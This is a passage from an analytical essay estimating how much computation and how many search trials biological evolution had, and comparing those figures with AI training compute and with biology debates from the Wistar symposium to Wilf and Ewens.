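| Higher-level model that lumps neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOPS | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² FLOP |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ FLOPS | 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ FLOPS | 4 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP |
| Detailed model with many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS | 3 × 10⁵⁰ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |

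Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches the product of their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small, and their description of the calculation doesn't explain the difference. Their least demanding models need a thousand times less computation than the simple neuron. Dividing by that thousand twice would give 10³¹, so the lower figure may be a mistake.

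The correction helps their argument. They wrote that even a century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and they assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years. At that pace, computers would reach 10³¹ FLOPS in almost exactly a century and 10³⁴ in about 120 years.

The total numbers of operations are a better measure of evolution's budget than the speeds, because the speeds depend on the arbitrary choice to finish the replay in a year. A ten-year replay would need a tenth of the speed but the same number of operations.

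Cotra calculated a total directly, and people usually mean her figure when they refer to the evolution anchor. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and Cotra assumed that a nematode's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. A population of 10²¹ nematodes therefore performs 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

Leaving out larger animals makes less difference than one might expect. Cotra notes that 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, a little less than the worms. But the human population was tiny for most of history, whereas animals with very small nervous systems have probably always been abundant. The ape-to-human stage also added little computation because populations were small. Even 10⁷ individuals with fully human brains would have performed only about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP over 10 million years, or one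 part in 30,000 of the total.

Cotra's total lies just below the corrected bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range. That range spans ten orders of magnitude entirely because of the choice of neuron model. Cotra's figure for *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, works out at about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's animals would have performed about 10⁴³ FLOP, a hundred times her total. Most of the remaining difference comes from their larger neuron count, and the rest comes from their longer time span.

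Cotra says she did not investigate her inputs very thoroughly and spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She also says 10⁴¹ may be too low, because it leaves out the precursors of true neurons and because, for ancestors with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

### Corrections to the evolution anchor

Critics of the evolution anchor have proposed totals as high as 10⁶⁰. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main proposals and pointed out that they mix the question of how much computation evolution actually used to produce human intelligence with the question of how much people would need to simulate something like evolution. Most of the largest corrections concern only the simulation.

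Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that someone rerunning evolution would have to simulate the world as well as the neurons, because neurons respond to stimuli from it. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, needs a simulated board as well as a neural network. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be. He mentions the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and at the other extreme an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere.

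Ahuja and Schmidt turned these suggestions into totals by assuming the hardware ran for a billion years. They got 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Minecraft and at least 4 × 10²⁹ for a simulation of the atmosphere. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹. The atmospheric figure is too high for a simulation of the atmosphere, because the computer simulates a day in about 25 minutes and so would need much less than a billion years to simulate a billion years.

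But these totals cover a single copy of each world, and no Minecraft world could hold 10²¹ worms. If every worm needed its own world, the environment would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, 50 million times as much as all the nervous systems. So Sempere's correction could be negligible or could add more than seven orders of magnitude, depending on how much of the environment the animals can share. Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, adds that the simulation would need body parts, such as sense organs and limbs, to connect the brains to their surroundings.

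The blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating molecules, because evolution works through changes in DNA. The calculation takes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allows one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider the factor of a million arbitrary and one FLOP far too little, because atoms interact and the computation needed to simulate them grows faster than their number. They also doubt that every atom in every human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

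A more basic problem with using 10⁶⁰ as an estimate of evolution's budget is that it measures the computation needed for a very literal simulation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free". A falling stone doesn't perform the calculations a physicist would need to predict its path, and evolution gained no extra trials from the complexity of the chemistry involved.

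Erdil instead set a limit using energy, and Ahuja and Schmidt lay out the steps. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, says that erasing one bit of stored information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules per year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so this energy could pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures per year. Erdil then reduces the number for several reasons:

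- One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the theoretical minimum.
- Most of the energy does not go into evolution, which takes off another factor of 100 to 1,000.
- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure 100 times as expensive.

Together, these reduce the number by a factor of 10¹⁰ to 10¹³. Erdil estimates 10³⁶ FLOP per year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Setting every factor to its lowest or highest value gives a range of 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP for the total.

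This method is attractive because it doesn't require counting worms or choosing a neuron model. But only its temperature correction follows from physics, and the other corrections are judgements. Without those judgements, the limit is about 10⁵⁴ erasures over a billion years, and even that doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Erdil's 10⁴⁵ is therefore a cautious guess and not a strict physical bound.

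Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy that people actually use. Converting joules into FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and using the efficiency of the whole body gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They regard both as upper bounds because they expect the average organism to process information less efficiently than a human. That expectation is questionable if the chemistry inside cells counts as computation. According to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than current supercomputers, relative to the sunlight it receives. For nervous systems alone, though, the energy-based estimates are within a factor of five of Cotra's estimate based on counting worms, which is reassuring.

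### How much of the budget went towards intelligence

Other corrections reduce the computation an engineer would need. Shulman and Bostrom observe that natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence and often worked against it. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to become useful. Much selection acted on unrelated traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept recurring. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, for instance by selecting for performance on intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

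Cotra adds that the size of a natural population depends on how many animals its habitat can support, so populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can drown in a flood that a stupid one escapes.

Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether an engineer would need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution; it could be any of these "for aught we know". The size of this saving matters more than almost any other input. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would reduce even their highest total, 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, to 3 × 10²⁶, which AI companies can already perform. Cotra's total is much smaller, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, but saving only five orders of magnitude would leave 10³⁶, far more than those companies can perform.

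None of these savings changes the size of evolution's computational budget. A lethal mutation still used up a trial, and a worm's neurons fired whether or not selection favoured intelligence. Erdil's separate allowance for luck, of up to six orders of magnitude, doesn't enlarge the budget either. But if selection for intelligence used only a small share of the budget, that share was enough to produce human minds. So the more computation was wasted, the easier the search must have been, unless evolution was lucky.

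### Operations are the cost of a trial

If evolution performed an estimated 10⁴¹ operations, it tested far fewer than 10⁴¹ candidates, because each animal is a single trial that uses many operations. A nematode that performs 10⁴ FLOP/s and lives for 10⁶ seconds performs 10¹⁰ operations in its life, so 10⁴¹ operations would be enough for 10³¹ nematodes. A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, the span that Cotra uses for growing up and reaching peak productivity, so the same total would be enough for about 10¹⁷ people.

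An animal uses nearly all its neural operations for moving, feeding, perceiving and learning. Natural selection responds only to how many offspring the animal leaves. If a human brain performed a thousand times as many operations, testing one human genotype would take a thousand times as much computation, but evolution would not have tested any more genotypes.

Bacteria account for nearly all of the 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells that have ever lived, but they have no neurons and so contributed no neural operations. Whether evolution could have found a genotype by blind search depends on how the number of organisms compares with the size of the search space. The number of operations becomes relevant when repeating the search on a computer, where every test requires computation.

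Complexity theorists count every step of an algorithm, including the steps it takes to check a candidate. But in the problems that Rich and colleagues use, candidates are quick to check and only their number can grow exponentially, so the exponential cost should be compared with the number of candidates evolution could test, not directly with 10⁴¹ operations. If a search needs 2¹²⁰ trials, or about 10³⁶, then 10⁴¹ operations would be enough only if each trial took fewer than about 75,000 operations. A nematode's nervous system performs that many in under eight seconds, which is too short a time to test whether the worm can survive.

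### Evolution's computation and the largest AI training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place by late 2026, but companies seldom publish the figures. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A reply notes that the statement covers most of the Claude models released during the year, so the largest may have used more. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forecast on the same forum, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026.

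Cotra estimates that evolution took a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. That is 10¹⁴ times larger than 10²⁷ FLOP, which by her estimates is a thousand times what a human brain performs in 32 years, or what the 10²¹ worms in her estimate together perform in 100 seconds.

Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, while the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold per year. If both trends continued, training runs would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, but each would cost more than 70 billion times as much as one does now. No company or government could afford that, so a full replay of evolution's neural computation won't be feasible unless computing becomes cheaper much faster than it has been.

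Cotra argues that engineers will need far less computation than a full replay of evolution. Her example is AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II using about 10²³ FLOP. She estimates that evolution's animals performed that many operations in less than a second, so if engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. She adds that AI systems have learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than it took to evolve those abilities. She estimated only about a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI built with 2020 methods would need more computation than her evolution anchor.

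These examples show that engineers can avoid much of evolution's waste, but less than it appears. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded games between people. Programs that recognise objects usually learn from photographs that people have labelled, and language models learn mostly from text that people have written. Evolution had already built the brains that played those games and wrote that text, and no training total includes the computation this took. AI companies resemble Dr Ingenia in this respect, the engineer in the proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, who could sample as much human behaviour as she liked.

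A language model can learn grammar, arithmetic and ways of arguing from text, without having to discover that these are useful to a creature that has none of them. Its 10²⁷ FLOP went into learning from minds that already exist. A fair comparison between engineers and evolution would require a system that reached human-level abilities without any human data, in an environment that nobody had designed to teach them.

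## What an exponential search costs, and how far the budget reaches

*N* blind trials can find a target of about log₂(*N*) bits, so any count of organisms limits what evolution could have found without selection. The table converts the main counts into lengths of DNA and protein, at two bits per DNA letter and about 4.3 bits per amino acid. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds.

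| Budget | Trials | Bits | DNA letters | Amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births in the human line since the split from gorillas | 4 × 10¹³ | 45 | 23 | 10 |
| Worm-like animals since the first neurons | 10³¹ | 103 | 51 | 24 |
| Cells with a new mutation | 3 × 10³⁷ | 124 | 62 | 29 |
| All cells that have ever lived | 10⁴⁰ | 133 | 66 | 31 |
| Highest total proposed for the evolution anchor, treated as if every operation were a trial | 10⁶⁰ | 199 | 100 | 46 |

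A typical protein is several hundred amino acids long, so a blind search by every cell in Earth's history would almost certainly have missed any particular protein of that length.

Errors in the budget hardly change this. A millionfold error moves the answer by only 20 bits, or ten DNA letters. Subramanian writes in a Caltech thesis that the mass of the visible universe would be enough to make one copy each of about 10⁷⁵ different proteins 100 amino acids long. Even that many trials would cover only 249 bits, or 58 amino acids.

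The number of bits in a target depends on its rarity as well as its length. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins of 100 amino acids, so finding a particular one takes 432 bits. If one sequence in 10³⁰ would do the same job, finding any of them takes only 100 bits, which is within evolution's computational budget. Much of the dispute over whether evolution had enough time is about how many sequences would have worked.

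### How large a problem the budget can cover

Two exponential searches can require vastly different numbers of steps. The table shows the largest problem solvable in 10⁴⁰ steps under several growth laws, counting each step as one trial.

| Steps needed for size *n* | Largest affordable *n* |
|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 133 |
| 1.1ⁿ | about 966 |
| 1.01ⁿ | about 9,300 |
| 2^(√*n*) | about 17,700 |
| *n*³ | about 2 × 10¹³ |

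Changing the base from 2 to 1.01 makes the largest problem that can be searched within the budget 70 times bigger. Raising the budget from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ makes it only one and a half times bigger, whatever the base. We therefore need to know both the base and *n* to tell whether evolution had enough computation for an exponential search.

A proof of NP-hardness gives neither number. Colouring a map with three colours is NP-hard, and a blind search through all 3ⁿ colourings of *n* regions would use up a budget of 10⁴⁰ trials at 84 regions. But there is a much faster method, because a flat map can always be split into smaller parts by removing relatively few regions. Its number of steps grows roughly as *c*^(√*n*), where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 2, the same budget would be enough for a map of 17,700 regions.

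The theorems about minds don't give a value of *n* for our ancestors either. In AI-by-Learning, *n* is the number of bits that describe a situation, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe an ape's situation. For 40 events, Rich and colleagues counted about 2²⁸⁸ toolboxes, so evolution can't have tried them all. Whether it needed to try more than a tiny fraction depends on the environments it faced.

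### Baum's argument against brute force

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that selection preserves only about 5 to 10 per cent of it, which is 300 to 600 million bits. Eric Baum estimated the program in human DNA at only about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Even that is 600,000 times as many bits as 10⁴⁰ blind trials could find.

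These figures measure length, which overstates how much a blind search would have to get right, because many slightly different genomes would also produce a human being. Blind search could still succeed only if all but 133 of Baum's 80 million bits were free to vary, but selection preserves letters because changing them tends to do harm. The part of the genome that specifies the brain is smaller than the whole, but nobody supposes it is as small as 133 bits.

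Baum made the argument against brute force in *What is Thought?* (2004), which Palermo (2020) quotes at length in *Book Review*. Baum imagines looking for the shortest computer program that prints a given string of data by trying every possible program in order of length. At 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ programs to try. (Baum wrote 10³³, which doesn't affect the argument.) He estimated that evolution went through about 10³⁵ creatures on the way to human beings. That is enough for an exponential search on strings of around 100 bits "but not much longer", so it would not be enough to find our DNA.

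He then supposes that a cleverer method finds the best program of *n* bits after checking only *n*⁴ possibilities. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10³¹, which 10³⁵ creatures could cover. Baum doesn't identify such a method. His calculation shows that evolution can't have searched blindly through whole genomes but could have completed some polynomial searches.

Not every polynomial search would have fit within evolution's budget. Searching *n*⁵ possibilities would take 3 × 10³⁹ trials, just inside the largest estimate of the budget, and searching *n*⁶ would take 3 × 10⁴⁷, far outside it. An exponential search that took 1.000001ⁿ trials would need only about 5 × 10³⁴, which Baum's 10³⁵ creatures could just manage. An intractable search could therefore have fit within the budget even where a tractable one did not. But nobody has proposed a search with a base that close to 1, and an exponential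 search with an ordinary base would far exceed the budget at this size.

Palermo doubts that evolution is much like a search for the shortest program, because it isn't clear which organism is the fittest (there are about 10¹⁶ ants and far fewer people) and genes don't have to reproduce a fixed set of data. Both objections are fair. Because many different outcomes count as success, evolution's task is easier than the one Baum described, but still far too hard for brute force.

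The mathematician Gregory Chaitin reached a comparable result in a formal model. His organisms are computer programs, and a program is fitter if it names a larger whole number. When mutations change random single points, which he describes as evolution by exhaustive search, the time needed to reach the largest number that any *N*-bit program can name grows exponentially with *N*.

### Many small targets or one large one

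Blind search becomes feasible again if evolution can find a genome in separate pieces. Suppose it has to find 1,000 targets of 30 bits each, and keeps each one it finds. Each target takes about 2³⁰ trials, or a billion, so all 1,000 take about 10¹², which is fewer than the number of births in the human line since the split from gorillas.

If none of the 30,000 bits makes any difference until all of them are right, the search takes 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ trials, or about 10⁹⁰³¹. No correction to the budget could make up for that. Searching in pieces would find the same amount of information, but the numbers of trials for the pieces would be added together instead of multiplied. The same principle applied to Moravec's device with 100 parts.

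With pieces this small, even a very large genome is within evolution's budget. Baum's 80 million bits would divide into about 2.7 million pieces of 30 bits, and finding them all would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ trials. A single piece of 200 bits would take about 10⁶⁰ trials. Whether the search is feasible therefore depends mostly on the size of the largest piece that evolution had to find with no reward for getting part of it right. How selection separates a large target into small ones, and when it fails to, depends on the fitness landscape.

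The number of generations may limit evolution's search before the number of trials does. Since the split from gorillas, the human line has had time for only about 200 changes, each with an advantage of 1 per cent, to spread one after another. For a thousand such changes to spread in that time, some would have had to spread at the same time.

Evolution can also make a piece smaller by reusing something it has already found. Baum's example is a gene called *ey*, which in effect codes for "build an eye here". A new gene of 1,000 letters could take up to 2,000 bits to specify. Choosing one of 1,000 existing genes to switch on takes about 10 bits, plus the bits needed to specify where and when. He argues that much of the evolution of animal bodies came from changes in how existing genes are regulated, so evolution was trying combinations of meaningful parts rather than meaningless strings of letters.

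### The Wistar symposium

People argued about whether evolution had enough time long before anyone applied the question to artificial intelligence. At two picnics in Geneva in the summer of 1965, the biologists Martin Kaplan and Hilary Koprowski heard four mathematically minded colleagues, Murray Eden, Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, Victor Weisskopf and Stanislaw Ulam, discuss their doubts about Darwinian theory. The biologists proposed a proper meeting, which took place at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia in April 1966. Moorhead and Kaplan (1967) published the papers and discussions in *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*.

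Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, compared the number of possible proteins with the number that had ever existed. A chain of 250 amino acids can take about 10³²⁵ forms. For a generous upper limit on the number of protein molecules that had existed, he imagined a layer of cells one centimetre thick over the whole Earth, with every protein molecule replaced each second for 10 billion years, which gave about 10⁵². In bits, searching every possible chain would take 1,080, and evolution could have managed at most 173.

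Eden put this argument under the heading "There is not nearly enough time available" in his working paper for the meeting. He compared the emergence of human beings to typing a thousand-volume library by starting with one meaningful phrase, retyping it with random mistakes and additions, and checking each time whether the result still meant something.

In the discussion, Eden pointed out that we are alive and that life had reached this state in relatively few generations, which amounted to what a mathematician might call "an existence theorem". He concluded that something must restrict the search, not that evolution hadn't happened. Either useful proteins are so common that almost any chain does something, or strong regularities make useful paths through the space easy to find. He thought the evidence was against the first possibility, because known proteins contain the various amino acids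 in suspiciously similar proportions. In his view it was "the character of the constraint that makes things possible, not the variation".

The geneticist Sewall Wright, a founder of the mathematical theory of natural selection, replied with the game of twenty questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from a million. Similarly, Wright said, fewer than 1,250 questions would identify any one of Eden's proteins, since five are enough to settle each of its 250 amino acids. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect, because each question in the game gets an informative answer, whereas natural selection can favor getting part of a protein right only if doing so affects reproduction.

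Eden agreed that a search needn't examine most of a space, but said he was concerned about the length of the path. He took two related chains from haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, and estimated that at least 120 mutations separated them. He calculated that a population of a million would take about 2.7 million generations to get from one to the other by the shortest path, if every step were an improvement. He called this "a little large but not implausible". But he expected the real path to have wandered, and guessed that it was many powers of ten longer. His case for a shortage of time depends on this guess, and he had no calculation to support it.

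Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, started from the same worry. If an eye needs a million successive mutations, then even if each has a probability of one half, the probability of getting them all is one half to the millionth power. Ulam then explained that this calculation is wrong because selection spreads each improvement through the population before the next one arrives, so the waiting times add up and the improbabilities don't multiply.

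Ulam's own rough model had 10¹¹ organisms, each living for a day. Each improvement raised the number of offspring by only one part in a million and took about 10⁷ generations to reach nearly everyone, so a million improvements, one after another, took about 10¹³ generations. At one generation a day, that is 27 billion years, six times the age of the Earth, though Ulam thought the number of generations wasn't so bad. The biologist Ernst Mayr objected that Ulam's advantage was absurdly small, since mutations with an advantage of 30 per cent were common, and that many improvements could spread at once. The first correction is enough by itself, since an advantage of just 1 per cent cuts the total in Ulam's model to about 10⁹ generations, or less than 3 million years.

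Schützenberger, from the University of Paris, had a different objection. He thought of a mutation as a typing error in a genetic text, and saw no reason why small changes to the text should produce small, sensible changes in an organism. When he and others made random changes to computer programs, he said, the chance of getting a program that ran at all was less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered that biologists already knew of small genetic changes with small, sensible effects. Replacing one amino acid in an enzyme can alter the acidity at which it works best, making the organism fitter in one environment and less fit in another. Schützenberger replied that he believed the examples but wanted to know the general principle behind them.

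Schützenberger's figure for computer programs has not held up as a general rule. Engineers have since evolved many working programs by random variation and selection, but usually with encodings chosen so that most small changes are harmless or at least leave the program runnable. This supports his narrower point that such a search needs some match between changes in the text and changes in what it does. Rich and colleagues wanted much the same thing when they asked theorists to say which features of the world make adaptation feasible.

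MacTutor's *Schützenberger's opposition to Darwinism* quotes a tribute to Schützenberger for pointing out that the time evolution needed exceeds the time available by "thousands of orders of magnitude". A search that had to get 30,000 bits right all at once would fall short by that much, but neither Darwin nor any of the biologists in the room thought evolution worked that way.

### Maynard Smith's network of proteins

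Three years later, Salisbury (1969) made the argument again in the *Nature* paper *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene*. He accepted that selection could preserve a useful gene, but argued that mutation would never supply one. Possible amino-acid sequences vastly outnumber the proteins that have ever existed, so he reasoned that if each gene is as unique as it seems, it is too improbable to have arisen by chance, and selection has nothing to work on.

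Maynard Smith (1970) replied in *Natural Selection and the Concept of a Protein Space* with a word game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, making a real word at every step. WORD becomes GENE in four steps, through WORE, GORE and GONE. There are 456,976 possible strings of four letters, but a player never has to look through them, because real four-letter words tend to have other real words as neighbours. The game works much less well with long words, because most eight-letter words have no real neighbours.

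Maynard Smith turned this into a condition. Let *N* be the number of proteins that a single mutation can produce from a working protein, and *f* the fraction of them that are at least as good as the original in some environment. If *fN* is greater than 1, each working protein leads on average to more than one other, and working proteins form a network that evolution can move through. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it by one amino acid. The genetic code allows a single mutation to produce about 1,000 of these, so *f* has to be greater than about one in 1,000.

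That condition applies to the neighbours of proteins that already work. Working sequences can be far rarer among all possible sequences without causing difficulty, because evolution doesn't draw sequences at random from the whole space. Salisbury assumed in his calculation that every new gene was such a random draw. Maynard Smith pointed out that new genes are thought to arise when a cell accidentally copies an existing gene and the copy then changes.

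His evidence that *fN* is greater than 1 was weaker than the argument itself. He had already stated the condition in *Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), and he later admitted that he had concluded it was met "as a convinced Darwinist", when biologists knew little about how proteins change. He inferred the shape of the landscape from evolution's success, much as Eden inferred his constraints. By 1970 biologists had found independent support for his conclusion, because many amino-acid substitutions had turned out to make little or no difference to how a protein works. At the Wistar meeting, the biochemist George Wald had said that it was hard to find even one such substitution in haemoglobin.

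Protein engineers now rely on Maynard Smith's picture. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* explains that they start with a protein that does the desired job a little and search similar sequences for improvements, because nobody could make all 10³⁹⁰ sequences of 300 amino acids. It is less clear how far the network extends, and *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* notes that researchers have few tools for tracing mutational paths between distantly related proteins.

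Even an extensive network wouldn't make every search quick. The condition *fN* > 1 means that evolution can usually move from one working protein to another, but not that it will reach a particular one, and the route there might be extremely long. Maynard Smith also set aside the origin of the first working proteins, which had no working neighbours to evolve from.

### Whether life could have tried every kind of protein

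In *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* (2008), Dryden, Thomson and White called the figure of 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids a "straw man", because the exact identity of most amino acids in a protein doesn't matter. Some theoretical models suggest that a protein's shape depends mainly on which amino acids attract water and which repel it. With only those two types, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. If only the 33 or so amino acids on the surface matter, there are about 10¹⁰. Many proteins also consist of separate sections of around 50 amino acids, which evolution could have found one at a time.

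Dryden and colleagues estimated an upper limit on how many sequences life has tried by assuming 10³⁰ bacteria with 10,000 genes each, and that every gene turned into an entirely new one every year for 4 billion years. That gives 4 × 10⁴³ sequences. Their lower limit, 4 × 10²¹, assumes a billion species with 1,000 genes each. They conclude that life may well have explored all of protein space "for all practical purposes", and that evolution would end up with similar proteins if it started again.

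Their arithmetic favours this conclusion more than it should. They say only one sequence per species changes in each yearly generation, which would make the lower limit 4 × 10¹⁸, a thousandth of the figure they report. They also say the upper limit covers every chain of 100 units drawn from three types, but there are 5 × 10⁴⁷ such chains, about 13,000 times that limit. If only about 3 × 10³⁷ cells have carried a new mutation, and each contributed one new sequence, the total is a millionth of their upper limit.

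The search with two types of unit still fits within the budget, since 10³⁰ is well below 3 × 10³⁷. But two types may not be enough. They may be enough to give a protein its overall shape, but an enzyme also needs particular chemical groups in particular places to do its job. Each amino acid that has to be exactly right adds as much as 3.3 bits to the original 100, so the smaller count of trials leaves room for about seven of them.

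Recent work suggests that life has left much of sequence space unexplored. Isakova (2026) asks whether natural proteins represent all the sequences that would work, since the members of each protein family descend from a single ancestor and have had to remain functional ever since. In *Identifying the limits of protein evolution* (2026), an account of the research, Isakova says there are "huge swaths of sequence space left to be explored". This doesn't strictly contradict Dryden and colleagues, who treat sequences as equivalent if they fold and function alike, because life could have missed nearly all individual sequences and still have tried most kinds of protein.

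Having the right proteins is also far from enough to build a brain. Humans and chimpanzees build very different brains from nearly the same proteins, so much of what evolution had to find was when and where cells make each protein, and how much of it.

Isakova's simulations also bear on the first proteins, the case Maynard Smith set aside. They suggest that mutation of a single original sequence could not have produced, in the time available, the variety of proteins in the last common ancestor of all living things. Isakova concludes that small pieces of DNA must have been shuffled and joined to make new genes. If so, early life faced a shortage of time and got round it by combining short sequences it already had.

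## What selection gains over blind search, and when it gains nothing

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins asked how likely a monkey at a typewriter would be to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, so with 26 letters and a space bar there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible lines of that length. A monkey typing whole lines at random would need about 10⁴⁰ attempts, which matches the highest estimate of the number of cells that have ever lived.

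Dawkins then changed the rules so that a letter is kept once it is right. Each letter now takes 27 random keystrokes on average, and the whole line takes 28 × 27, or 756. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) explains that the number of possible lines grows exponentially with length, but the number of changes separating any two lines grows only in proportion to it. No two lines of 28 characters are more than 28 changes apart. The toy genome of 100 sites was easy to search for the same reason.

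The example assumes that each correct letter raises fitness, whatever the other letters are. Suppose the monkey could keep only complete words. METHINKS alone would then take about 2.8 × 10¹¹ attempts, 729 times as many as WEASEL, and the shorter words would add almost nothing. If only the full line counted, the monkey would again need about 10⁴⁰ attempts.

### A whole genome in a few hundred rounds

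Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, applied the same idea to genomes. They imagine that evolution has to replace the genes at *L* places in a genome with better versions, and that a random try at any one place succeeds with probability 1/*K*. If all *L* replacements had to turn up in the same round, the search would take about *K*ᴸ rounds. If the population keeps each success and goes on trying only at the other places, the average number of rounds is about

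(ln *L* + 0.58) / ln(*K*/(*K* − 1)) + 1/2,

which is roughly *K* × ln *L*. The logarithm appears because each round settles about one in *K* of the places that remain. The number remaining shrinks by a constant proportion, so doubling the size of the genome adds only a fixed number of rounds.

In Wilf and Ewens's example, *L* is 20,000 and *K* is 40. They get *K* by supposing that each newborn carries about five new mutations in its genes or in regions that regulate them. A million births a year would then supply 250 mutations per gene, and if one in 10,000 is an improvement, each gene has about a 1 in 40 chance of improving each year. There are about 10³²⁰⁴¹ possible combinations (the paper prints 10³⁴⁰⁴⁰), yet by their estimate selection needs only about 390 rounds, or 414 with a smaller term that they leave out of their headline figure.

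A round in this example is a year's births, so a population would replace all 20,000 of its genes in about four centuries, which no real population could do. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that chance eliminates many beneficial mutations before they spread. A mutation with an advantage of 1 per cent survives about 2 per cent of the time, which raises *K* to 2,000 and the average number of rounds to about 21,000. A surviving mutation would need about 2,800 generations to spread through a million individuals. If 20,000 mutations each gave an advantage of 1 per cent, an individual with all of them would have to leave 10⁸⁶ times as many offspring as one with none.

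These corrections make the search slower but not exponential again. The formula assumes that each gene has a better version that helps immediately, whatever the other genes are like. If that assumption fails, the search could become exponential again. With enough epistasis, selection may have no improvement to preserve until several changes are in place together, and the formula no longer applies.

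### How many bits selection can store in a generation

The limit on offspring also limits how much selection can achieve, which we can measure in bits per generation. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* names the geneticist Motoo Kimura as one of the first to treat natural selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment. According to *Why have sex?* (MacKay, 2002), Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation in 1961, defining a generation as the time in which a population could double. When half of all offspring die before reproducing, a variant can at most double its share of the population in each generation. A variant carried by one individual in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to reach everyone. Singling out one in 1,024 amounts to ten bits, so selection gains at most one bit per generation.

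Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. He measures information in the traits of a species instead of in its DNA. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. If mating pairs average *N* offspring, the limit is log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation over the long run. Four offspring allow one bit, and 20,000 eggs allow about 13. This limit covers all the traits under selection together, including immune defences and limbs, so Worden expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation.

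The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Parents produce twice as many children as the population can hold, and only the fitter half survive.

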